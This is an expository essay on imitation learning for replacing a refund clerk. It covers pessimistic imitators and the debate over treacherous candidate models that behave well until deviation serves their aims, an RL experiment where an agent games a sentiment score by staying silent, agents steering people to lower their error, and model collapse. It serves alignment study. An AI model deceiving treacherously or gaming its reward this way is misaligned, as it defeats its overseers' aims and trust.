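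Cohen and colleagues accept that a computer model will never match a real person exactly. Suppose the clerk refuses to accept a driver's card as evidence from one particular courier, but in every model on the list she treats all couriers alike. The models then agree, so the imitator accepts the card without asking, because checking for disagreement can't catch a mistake that all the models share. Cohen and colleagues think the imitator might still be safe if the closest model on the list rarely causes bad events, but they have not proved it.

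Someone also has to choose α without knowing w. The imitator may drop the true model if α is too high, and it keeps asking about very unlikely possibilities if α is too low. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) involves a similar choice for an earlier agent that pursues rewards. That agent considers enough models of the world to cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief, plans for the worst of them, and defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better. According to a comment on a forum post by michaelcohen, Cohen warned that this agent may always defer if it is cautious enough to be confidently safe.

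When Cohen presented the newer imitator on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), the main dispute was over how many questions it would ask. The worry was that a candidate model might be a program with its own aims that predicts the demonstrator correctly until a wrong prediction would serve those aims. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a hard case in which N models err at different moments. Each question may then eliminate only one model, so a million models could require about a million questions.

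Cohen agreed that this could happen but thought it far-fetched, because a typical observation rules out a large share of the wrong models. If each answer halves the list, about 20 questions are enough to narrow a million models down to one. Christiano replied that the correct model might be 100 bits longer than a treacherous one. The ratio of their weights would then be about 2¹⁰⁰, and asking a number of questions proportional to that ratio would be unworkable. Cohen guessed that the correct model would be the shorter one, because a treacherous model has to work out both the truth and when to depart from it.

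Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, proposed a rule under which the agent asks for help less often. The rule assumes that the treacherous models have a combined weight of at most ε. When choosing between two actions, the agent compares the total weight of the models that predict each one. If one action leads by more than ε, the treacherous models cannot account for the lead, so the agent takes that action. Otherwise it asks for help. Christiano accepted that this solved the problem for a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, provided that ε is not too large compared with the weight of the true model. He thought there was a significant chance that ε is at least 2¹⁰⁰ times that weight.

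The bound on events also requires the world to be *fair*, meaning that an action has the same effects whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. The demonstrator's later choices must also not depend on who acted earlier. Fairness fails if customers treat software differently from a clerk. It also fails when the demonstrator has information the imitator lacks, even if nobody knows who acted, because the clerk's note that a parcel is lost is reliable and the imitator's is a guess. Asking for help does not solve this, because the imitator's models can all predict that she writes "lost" half the time, and then it has no reason to ask her.

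Finally, the demonstrator must always be available. The imitator asks less often over time but may never stop asking, so the shop has to keep someone who can still settle difficult claims. Waiting for an answer can also do harm. Christiano raised the possibility of many AI systems built this way all stopping to wait at once.

### Other ways to know when to ask

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of weighted models with a measure of distance between states. Before the agent takes an action, it looks for the most similar state in which the mentor demonstrated that action. If that state is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor for help. It also occasionally asks at random, so that it keeps learning in familiar states.

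The agent's average shortfall from the mentor provably goes to zero over time, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. The shortfall is measured against a mentor who acted from the start, so a mistake that ruins everything afterwards counts in full. The method does not need a posterior over every possible policy, which is usually impossible to compute.

However, the number of questions over T steps can grow like

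T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n = 1, and about 530,000 when n = 10. The mentor's policy must also belong to a sufficiently simple class, and what is safe in one state must be nearly as safe in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which usually carry similar risks. For the refund shop, "the parcel has not arrived" and "the parcel has now arrived" differ by one word but call for opposite actions, so a simple comparison of the text would not do.

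When no mentor is available, an agent might decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies this option in a simpler setting, where the agent repeatedly sees an input and either acts or abstains. The agent can learn to do well if the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. But Plaut proves that if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out when acting would be beneficial.

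In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) apply similar caution to several existing AI models, without needing to know which ones are safe. A program picks one of the models at random and draws an answer from it. The program is more likely to accept the answer if even the models that give it the lowest probabilities still give it a reasonable one. After rejecting R answers, the program abstains. The chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the safest models.

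This method needs only answers and their probabilities, so developers can run it on current language models. But two harmless models may write very different texts, and their overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. When it does, the program nearly always abstains. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap on short, constrained answers, so the method suits deciding whether to approve a claim better than writing a letter to the customer. The guarantee covers one answer at a time, and the risk can build up over a long case.

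### Reinforcement learning held close to an imitator

Developers usually want an agent that does better than the people it copied, so they follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a high score r and charges a price β for moving away from the starting policy π_ref. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that this training aims for:

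π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

Suppose the imitator gives a strange action a probability of one in a million, but that action scores 1 and every other action scores 0. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the action's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the agent takes it more than 99 per cent of the time. Only a probability of exactly zero would rule the action out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every token some probability, although whole texts can be extremely unlikely.

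The safety of this approach therefore depends on how firmly the imitator rules out actions the demonstrator would never take. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages over all its models, does not rule them out firmly enough in new situations.

Part of the trouble is that divergence depends on the direction of comparison. Training an imitator makes D(demonstrator ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty for departing from the imitator keeps D(agent ‖ imitator) small, but neither limits D(agent ‖ demonstrator). Suppose the clerk never insults a customer, and the imitator does so 1 per cent of the time but otherwise matches the clerk. The clerk's divergence from the imitator is then only about 0.01. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from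 the clerk.

Their main theorem shows how an agent can exploit this. Adding one rule to any model of the clerk gives an altered model that, after the first claim for a download code, does whatever earns the highest score. Until such a claim comes in, the two models make identical predictions, so the recordings fit both equally well. A Bayesian imitator that favours short programs must therefore give the altered model some weight. If the extra rule takes 30 bits to write, that weight is at least about a billionth of the original's.

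The same reasoning applies to every model on the list, so the imitator assigns a probability of about one in a billion to a clerk who starts chasing the score. When the first download code arrives, the agent can switch to that behaviour, which adds a total of about 30 bits of divergence however long it continues. If the score is customer satisfaction, the agent might pay every claim in full from then on.

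More recordings help very little. As they accumulate, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that no computer can run, and the result is dangerous only if trying to maximise the score is dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and another program scored how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers limited the agent's divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. Each nat allows a behaviour to become about e (2.7) times as likely.

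The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated the student's silence as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty replies, after which the original model also predicted more of them. A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that appears in about one in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers stay silent in even that small a share of real conversations. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time.

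Silence did not become less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, and with a budget of 20 nats it became more frequent. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average divergence per token is low. The experiment involved only a few training runs and used a crude score. It supports the idea that agents exploit simple behaviour that the imitator has not ruled out, but it doesn't test whether the highest-scoring behaviour is generally simple.

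The proposed remedy is to use the pessimistic imitator as the starting policy. While it keeps the true model, it gives no action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so

D(agent ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ D(agent ‖ demonstrator)

Any limit on the left side then limits the right side too. In the download-code example, suppose the true model is one in which the clerk never pays a code claim without a check. The imitator keeps that model, so it gives unchecked payment a probability of zero, and no score can raise that probability. If the models disagree so much that no action fits within the limit, the agent has to ask for help or stop.

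This relies on all the assumptions of the pessimistic imitator, including that there is someone to ask. Cohen and colleagues also had no practical way to build one. Training several networks and using the lowest probability any of them gives might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks may all miss the same possibility.

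In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. People can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour may limit what an agent can achieve. They aim for an agent that does somewhat better than people without doing anything catastrophic.

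## How other people respond once the human is replaced

Even an exact copy of the clerk's policy can lead to different events. For example, customers might discover its £20 limit and send in claims for £19. The pessimistic imitator's bound on unlikely events doesn't cover such cases because it assumes a fair world.

Colleagues and customers' AI agents can adjust too. A warehouse colleague who used to double-check the clerk's parcel numbers may stop, assuming that a program makes no typing errors. A customer's AI agent can send 40 versions of a complaint and keep the wording that gets the largest payment, which few people would have had the patience to do with the clerk. Some of these responses depend on what the replacement does, and others on knowing that it is a machine.

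### Retraining on people who have adjusted

A prediction is *performative* when it changes the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) give the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They describe such effects with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears once a model with settings θ is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes D(θ) is the same for every θ.

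Engineers usually deal with changing data by retraining:

next θ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)

Suppose the clerk refunded an average of 10 per cent of the price when a parcel came late, and raised her offer if a customer held out. The imitator copies both habits. Nobody knew the clerk's average, but customers compare notes about the software and hold out for 10 per cent plus half its current rate. Each month the shop retrains the imitator on the latest claims. The rate rises from 10 per cent to 15, then to 17.5, and eventually levels off at 20. The imitator matches its latest data exactly in every round, yet the shop ends up paying twice what it did under the clerk. If the shop never retrained it, the opening offer would stay at 10 per cent, but claims would still close at 15.

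The outcome depends on how strongly customers respond to the current rate:

| Round of retraining | 10 + 0.5 × rate | 10 + 1 × rate | 10 + 1.2 × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 30 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 40 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 50 | 74.4 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 60 | 99.3 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 100 (full price) | 100 (full price) |

With a multiplier of 0.5, each round halves the distance to 20. If the multiplier is 1 or more, the rate rises until it reaches the full price, and would rise indefinitely without that limit.

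Perdomo and colleagues call a model *stable* if retraining it on the data it brings about returns the same model. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the *sensitivity*, the furthest that the data can move when the settings change by one unit. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which must be bowl-shaped. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, state that after k rounds the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance. If the loss is the squared error, β and γ are equal, so εβ/γ in the refund example is the multiplier, 0.5.

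Sensitivity (ε) is higher when people can adjust more easily. Perdomo and colleagues built a credit-scoring simulation in which applicants alter features such as their number of open credit lines, and they alter them more when doing so is easier. The imitator replies instantly, which makes it easy for people to test different claims, so replacing the clerk could raise ε even if the policy stays the same.

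Retraining can also make the imitator alternate between two policies. Suppose it asks for photographs whenever at least half of last month's claims were false. If it asks, nobody lies, so it stops asking the next month. Then everybody lies, and it starts asking again. Perdomo and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that a stable model need not exist when people's response changes abruptly. If the response is continuous and the rate has lower and upper limits, there must be some rate that people respond to by producing that same rate, as economists proved in the 1950s. But in two columns of the table, that rate is the full price.

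Perdomo and colleagues show that the guarantee also requires strong curvature, without which retraining can fail to settle no matter how weakly people respond. Like DAgger's guarantee, the theorem therefore does not cover most neural networks, so a real imitator might not settle even when its customers respond mildly.

### A stable model need not be the best one

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because no other model has lower loss on the data that a stable model brings about. Another model might still do better once people had adjusted to that model instead. The model with the lowest loss on its own D(θ) is called *performatively optimal*.

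An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers and a setting added, shows the difference. The imitator predicts how likely each customer is to dispute a decision. Customers fall into two equal groups, and if they didn't react to how the imitator treated them, 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other would dispute. But the imitator is curt with customers it predicts are likely to dispute, which provokes them, and gracious with the rest. For each percentage point its prediction is above or below 50 per cent, the true rate rises or falls by a quarter of a point.

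| Model | Prediction for the first group | True rate once in use | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the clerk's records | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Performatively optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model's predictions are off by ten points, but it has the lowest error because it makes people easier to predict. It provokes more disputes in the first group and prevents some in the second. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering* and distinguish it from learning. Ordinary retraining does not optimize for steering, but an agent rewarded for low error after its release would get more reward by steering.

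When people respond only weakly, the stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most proportional to ε/γ. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a stable model is much easier to recognise than an optimal one. An engineer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on its own data, but checking whether it is optimal would require knowing how people would respond to every other model.

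A pilot can also mislead. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that change the behaviour of a test group, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, people's reactions make the predictions true in the test group but false in the population. The paper illustrates its results with German employment records. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and the more people they send to training because of the predictions, the weaker the guarantee about how well the model will work elsewhere. If the refund shop tries its imitator on one customer in 20, those customers may be too few to learn from each other, so the trial would not show how far the rate will climb.

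### The same results until someone deviates

Retraining is not needed for trouble of this kind. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, whose subtitle is "Value is Easy, Regret is Hard", concerns a coordinator that recommends actions to several people, such as an app that suggests routes to drivers. In it, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) compare two ways of judging an imitator of the coordinator:

- The *value gap* is the most that any person loses when the imitator replaces the demonstrator, if everyone follows the recommendations.
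- The *regret gap* is the imitator's regret minus the demonstrator's. A coordinator's regret here means the most that any one person could gain by deviating from its recommendations.

This is not the "regret" by which theorists judge a single imitator.

A simplified refund case shows how the two gaps can differ. The clerk offers £10 for a late parcel, and the customer accepts in every recording. If a customer had refused and threatened to leave a bad review, the clerk would have repeated the offer, and the customer would have gained nothing and wasted £1 worth of time. The imitator has no recording of a threat, and its network happens to respond to one by paying £40.

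| What the customer does | Customer's gain under the clerk | Customer's gain under the imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the offer | £10 | £10 |
| Refuses and threatens | £9 | £39 |

If everyone accepts, the clerk and the imitator get identical results, so the value gap is zero. Nobody gains by threatening the clerk, so her regret is zero, but a customer who threatens the imitator gains £29, so the regret gap is £29. If 100 customers a month discover this, the shop pays out an extra £3,000. The clerk handled threats well enough that customers gained nothing by making them, so the recordings contain no threats and don't show how she handles them.

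Tang and colleagues prove that this gap can be almost as large as the task allows. In their example, two players follow a coordinator for T steps. The imitator gives the same recommendations as the demonstrator in every state that arises when both players obey, so nobody could tell the two apart even with unlimited recordings. But a player can gain T − 2 points by disobeying the imitator twice, while disobeying the demonstrator never gains anything. Letting the imitator practise in the environment, as inverse reinforcement learning does, is not enough to close the gap, because the imitator cannot learn from practice what the demonstrator would have recommended after a player disobeyed.

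They give two remedies, both of which assume that the demonstrator could limit the damage from any single step to u. Each remedy then bounds the regret gap at the order of uTε, where ε is the imitator's error under its worst-case deviation.

ALICE reweights recordings towards the states the imitator reaches. *MALICE* extends this to the states that people's deviations lead to. It needs no new labels, but the demonstrator must have visited every state on at least some share β of steps. In the refund shop, this means some customers must have threatened the clerk in the recordings. Plain cloning also has a guarantee under this assumption, but it is weaker by a factor of 1/β, which is 10,000 if the rarest state takes up one step in 10,000.

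*BLADES* drops that requirement and instead extends DAgger by also asking the demonstrator about the states that follow each deviation. The shop could have staff play customers who refuse offers, make threats or send doctored photographs, while the clerk says how she would respond. This would require the clerk to be available and the list of tricks to include those that real customers later invent. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions of both methods to future work, so no experiments show how well they work with people.

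### What people did when a machine took over

The best field evidence comes from debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese consumer lender that phones borrowers who miss a payment. The lender randomly assigned some overdue debts to human callers throughout, and others to an AI caller for the first four days of calls and to humans after that.

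By the end of those four days, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money, a shortfall of 24 per cent. Human callers then narrowed the gap to 2 points on day 10 of the delay and 0.8 on day 30, but it was still 0.7 points after a year. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth.

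The basic theory of performative prediction doesn't account for this persistence, because it assumes that people respond only to the model now in use. If their response also depends on earlier models, the shop can't undo the effect of a bad imitator just by bringing the clerk back.

On the first call a borrower answered, the AI got a promise to pay 21 percentage points less often than a human did. Borrowers who made a promise to the AI were also 20 points less likely to have paid by the end of that day than those who made one to a human. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. This is an inference, since borrowers chose whether to promise and those who promised the AI may have differed from those who promised a human.

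The size of the effect is also weak evidence of how borrowers would respond to an exact copy of a human caller. The AI sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and answered from scripts in an easily recognised synthetic voice. It called less often than human callers did, and its conversations were about half a minute shorter. The experiment therefore measured the effect of replacing people with this system, including its weaker conversation. The calls date from 2021 to 2023, and current voice systems are far more capable.

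Choi and colleagues looked for signs that the lasting damage was specific to AI. Borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced person also paid less at first, but they caught up almost completely. But these human callers were much more effective than the AI, so a person as ineffective as the AI might have done the same lasting harm.

An upgrade helped the AI collect 3 points more in its first days, but the human callers who took over on day 6 collected about 3 points less because the cases left to them were harder.

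An older experiment described by Choi and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of a machine's behaviour from the effect of knowing it is a machine. Luo and colleagues (2019) found that AI callers could be as good as proficient salespeople at selling loan renewals, but their success rate fell by 80 per cent when they began by disclosing that they were AI. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports a similar pattern in recent laboratory work. People showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that an AI was deciding for their partner, but behaved normally when they were unsure.

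For a refund shop, the main question is whether customers lie more to software. In *No one is watching*, Espartel, Rohden and Araújo ran a pilot and three experiments in 2026, using scenarios set in airlines and computer shops. People dealing with an AI agent reported stronger intentions to behave unethically than people dealing with an employee. They also felt less judged, which statistically accounted for the difference. The effect was strongest among people who cared less about being moral and were unlikely to be caught. Prompting people to think about being judged did not make them feel more judged by the AI. The experiments measured only stated intentions, so they don't show how many customers would actually file a false claim.

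How a company presents the change seems to matter. In field and online experiments, customers of shops run by AI were less willing to volunteer or donate than customers of shops run by people (NTU Singapore, 2026). The difference disappeared when the business said it had introduced the AI to benefit customers, for instance by making shopping less stressful. Volunteering and donating are quite different from being honest about a refund, and no one has yet tested whether such a message would also reduce false claims.

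## What happens when human demonstrators become scarce

Most of the remedies so far, from DAgger to the pessimistic imitator that may never stop asking for help, rely on a clerk who still knows the work. Once the shop has replaced its clerks, it can lose four things:

- *Fresh demonstrations.* No new recordings show how people would deal with new products or new kinds of fraud.
- *People able to correct the imitator.* The clerks retire or change jobs, and the shop has hired no beginners to follow them.
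- *Skill among the people who remain.* A supervisor who used to settle 25 claims a day and now settles two a month may judge them less well.
- *A record of changing aims.* Clerks would have adapted to a new consumer law, or to customers who had come to dislike waste. The old recordings show only what the clerks wanted at the time.

One loss can occur without the others. For example, a retired clerk on call can still correct the imitator's mistakes, but she may not know what the shop would now consider fair.

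### Learning from copies of copies

When human recordings run out, the cheapest source of training data is the imitator's own output. Developers of language models are also tempted to train on model output, because their demand for text far exceeds the supply of good human writing, according to *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025).

Suppose the clerks' refunds for late parcels followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 10 per cent of the price. The shop fits a normal distribution to 100 of these refunds, and the first imitator draws its refunds from the fitted curve. The shop then fits a second imitator to 100 of the first imitator's refunds, a third to 100 of the second's, and so on.

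The standard maximum-likelihood fit takes the variance to be the average squared distance of the refunds from their own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the result is on average a little too small:

expected fitted variance = (1 − 1/n) × true variance

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent a generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original. Most runs keep less than that, because a few runs with a wide spread pull up the average. The median run keeps only about 13 per cent. The centre of the curve also drifts, typically by 0.8 of the clerks' original standard deviation. The hundredth imitator therefore varies its refunds much less than the clerks did, and centres them on a different amount.

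Rare actions can vanish. If the clerks waived the photograph for one customer in 100, perhaps after a bereavement, a sample of 100 claims has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such case. An imitator that copies the frequencies in that sample never waives the photograph, and neither does any imitator trained on its work. After ten generations, there is about an 84 per cent chance that the habit has disappeared.

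Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found similar damage in real models and named it *model collapse*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on text generated by the previous model, and the successors got worse at predicting real articles. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The damage was minor when the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in every generation.

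### Keeping the human originals

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that developers usually keep their old data when they make new data. They trained successive generations of language models, image models and models of molecules. The models deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed about as good as the first generation when the output was added to all the earlier data, including the original human data.

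In the refund example, if the shop keeps all its data, the batch added in round j makes up only 1/j of the total. Its random error therefore moves the average by 1/j as much as it would if the shop kept only that batch, and adds 1/j² as much to the squared error. Over all rounds, these additions are proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a limit of the same form for linear regression.

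| After 100 generations of 100 refunds each | New data replace old | Shop keeps all data |
|---|---|---|
| Human share of the training data | 0% | 1% |
| Expected variance, compared with the clerks' | 37% | 98% |
| Expected squared error of the average refund, compared with the first imitator's | 63 times | 1.6 times |

The damage stays small even though the human share of the data keeps shrinking. *Model collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes*, a November 2026 paper cited in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), concerns the exact condition under which this happens in repeated fitting of normal distributions.

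Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replace human data, but finds that keeping even 1 per cent of human data changes this result. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys both sides, reports a proof of *strong* collapse, in which enlarging the training set stops improving the model when as little as 0.1 per cent of the data is synthetic. It also reports the counterargument that many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training.

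Much of this dispute comes from different definitions. Collapse can mean that models get worse with every generation until they are useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data, and counts a significantly worse result as collapse. The right-hand column of the table shows collapse by this definition but not by the usual one. By the hundredth generation the shop has 10,000 refunds. If clerks had made all of them, the squared error would be a hundredth of the first imitator's, but in the table it is 1.6 times the first imitator's. The 9,900 synthetic refunds have done little harm, but they have added no information about the clerks. Keeping the original refunds therefore preserves the information the shop already has, but does not make up for the demonstrations it no longer collects.

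A chain of agents, each trained to copy the last, can become stable without staying faithful to the original humans. Agents trained to imitate refund clerks, for example, could stabilize on a tidier rule than any clerk followed. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* uses a mathematical model of simple neural networks that learn a language from one another. It predicts that the generations converge on a stable, well-structured set of data, though the result so far covers only linear networks.

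### Do people keep the skill to correct?

The best-known evidence on fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for precancerous growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

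Doctors working without AI found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations afterwards. This drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

On days with the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3 per cent. Someone who compared these days only with the days when it was switched off would have credited the AI with a gain of 2.9 points, although the rate had been higher before the AI arrived. The refund shop could make the same mistake if its remaining clerks get worse, because the imitator would look better by comparison without having improved.

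The study has serious weaknesses, many of which Budzyń and colleagues list themselves. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tiredness or lack of time could explain the drop. Osmani also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The average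 number of advanced growths per examination did not change. In a later reply to letters, the Polish team said the work was designed to generate hypotheses.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases, and counted how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

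| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. But the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The inexperienced doctors also had about 17 months of extra practice between those phases, which could have hidden a loss.

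Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore fade once people work alone again. A clerk who supervises the imitator and occasionally takes over is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

The doctors still carried out every examination and the AI only marked areas on the screen, so neither study shows what happens to someone who stops doing the job. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

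People can also fail to acquire a skill at all. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes *deskilling*, the loss of an ability someone already has, from *never-skilling*, in which a beginner doesn't learn because AI does the work that would have taught them. It adds *mis-skilling*, in which someone learns the AI's errors. If the shop trains a new supervisor by having her watch the imitator, she may learn its mistakes along with the job and then approve them.

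### Fewer beginners and fewer public answers

The best recent data on beginners come from the payroll company ADP. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares American occupations with more and less exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent.

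Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The fall is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and also appears in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers grew in jobs that depend more on knowledge gained through practice.

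Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends also began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Total employment has hardly moved. Fortune (2026) reports that in April the most exposed occupations employed 0.2 per cent fewer people than a year earlier.

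These figures count jobs, so they don't directly measure how many demonstrations people produce or how good their corrections are. But they suggest how a shortage of correctors could be delayed. A shop that stops hiring beginners still has its experienced clerks, and may not notice that it has no one to replace them until they leave. Recordings are also most likely to miss the kind of knowledge these clerks gained through practice.

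Public demonstrations have fallen much further. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, people asked 1,442 questions in July 2026. PPC Land puts the decline since the 2014 peak at more than 99 per cent. Each question used to give anyone training a model a real problem, several attempted solutions and other programmers' votes on those solutions.

AI is only one cause of Stack Overflow's decline. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, a slow decline began around June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and ChatGPT sped it up. Techzine reports that many users blame hostile moderators. The question count leaves out answers, edits and readers of the archive, which holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers.

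Programmers still solve problems, but many now bring them to an AI model in a private conversation, where its developer may be able to see how the programmers respond but the public cannot. Routine questions have moved most, and Knowledge at Wharton suggests that sites like Stack Overflow may become more specialised as they shrink. If most of the missing questions repeated old ones, the loss of useful demonstrations may be smaller than the drop in questions. The figures are good evidence that one public record of current human practice has nearly stopped growing, but we can infer little from them about programmers' skill.

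### What could replace the missing people

The shop should store its old recordings whatever else it does, because they keep copying errors from building up, as the table of refunds shows. They keep the agents faithful to how the clerks acted on the kinds of claim recorded. They preserve the clerks' purposes only as they were when the clerks left, and only as far as the clerks' actions reveal them. The recordings also contain the clerks' bad habits, which only someone who questioned the recordings themselves would notice.

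Unlike recordings, an AI teacher can answer questions about any state the imitator reaches, as in the studies of models that fix software bugs. The imitator then becomes faithful to the teacher in its actions, and to people only as far as the teacher is. If the teacher settles 5 per cent of claims wrongly and the imitator copies it perfectly, the imitator makes the same errors, and a test of agreement between the two finds none of them.

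A second AI teacher helps if it makes different mistakes. If two teachers each get 5 per cent of claims wrong independently, both are wrong on only 0.25 per cent, and their other errors show up as disagreements. But if both learned from the same recordings, they may get the same 5 per cent wrong.

Simulators expose an imitator to the consequences of its actions, so they can help preserve faithfulness in outcome, but only as far as the simulated world responds like the real one. The shop would have to build its simulated customers from records of how people treated a human clerk. If real customers lie more to software than to a clerk, neither the imitator nor the simulator will account for it, and the shop will discover the problem only when it loses money.

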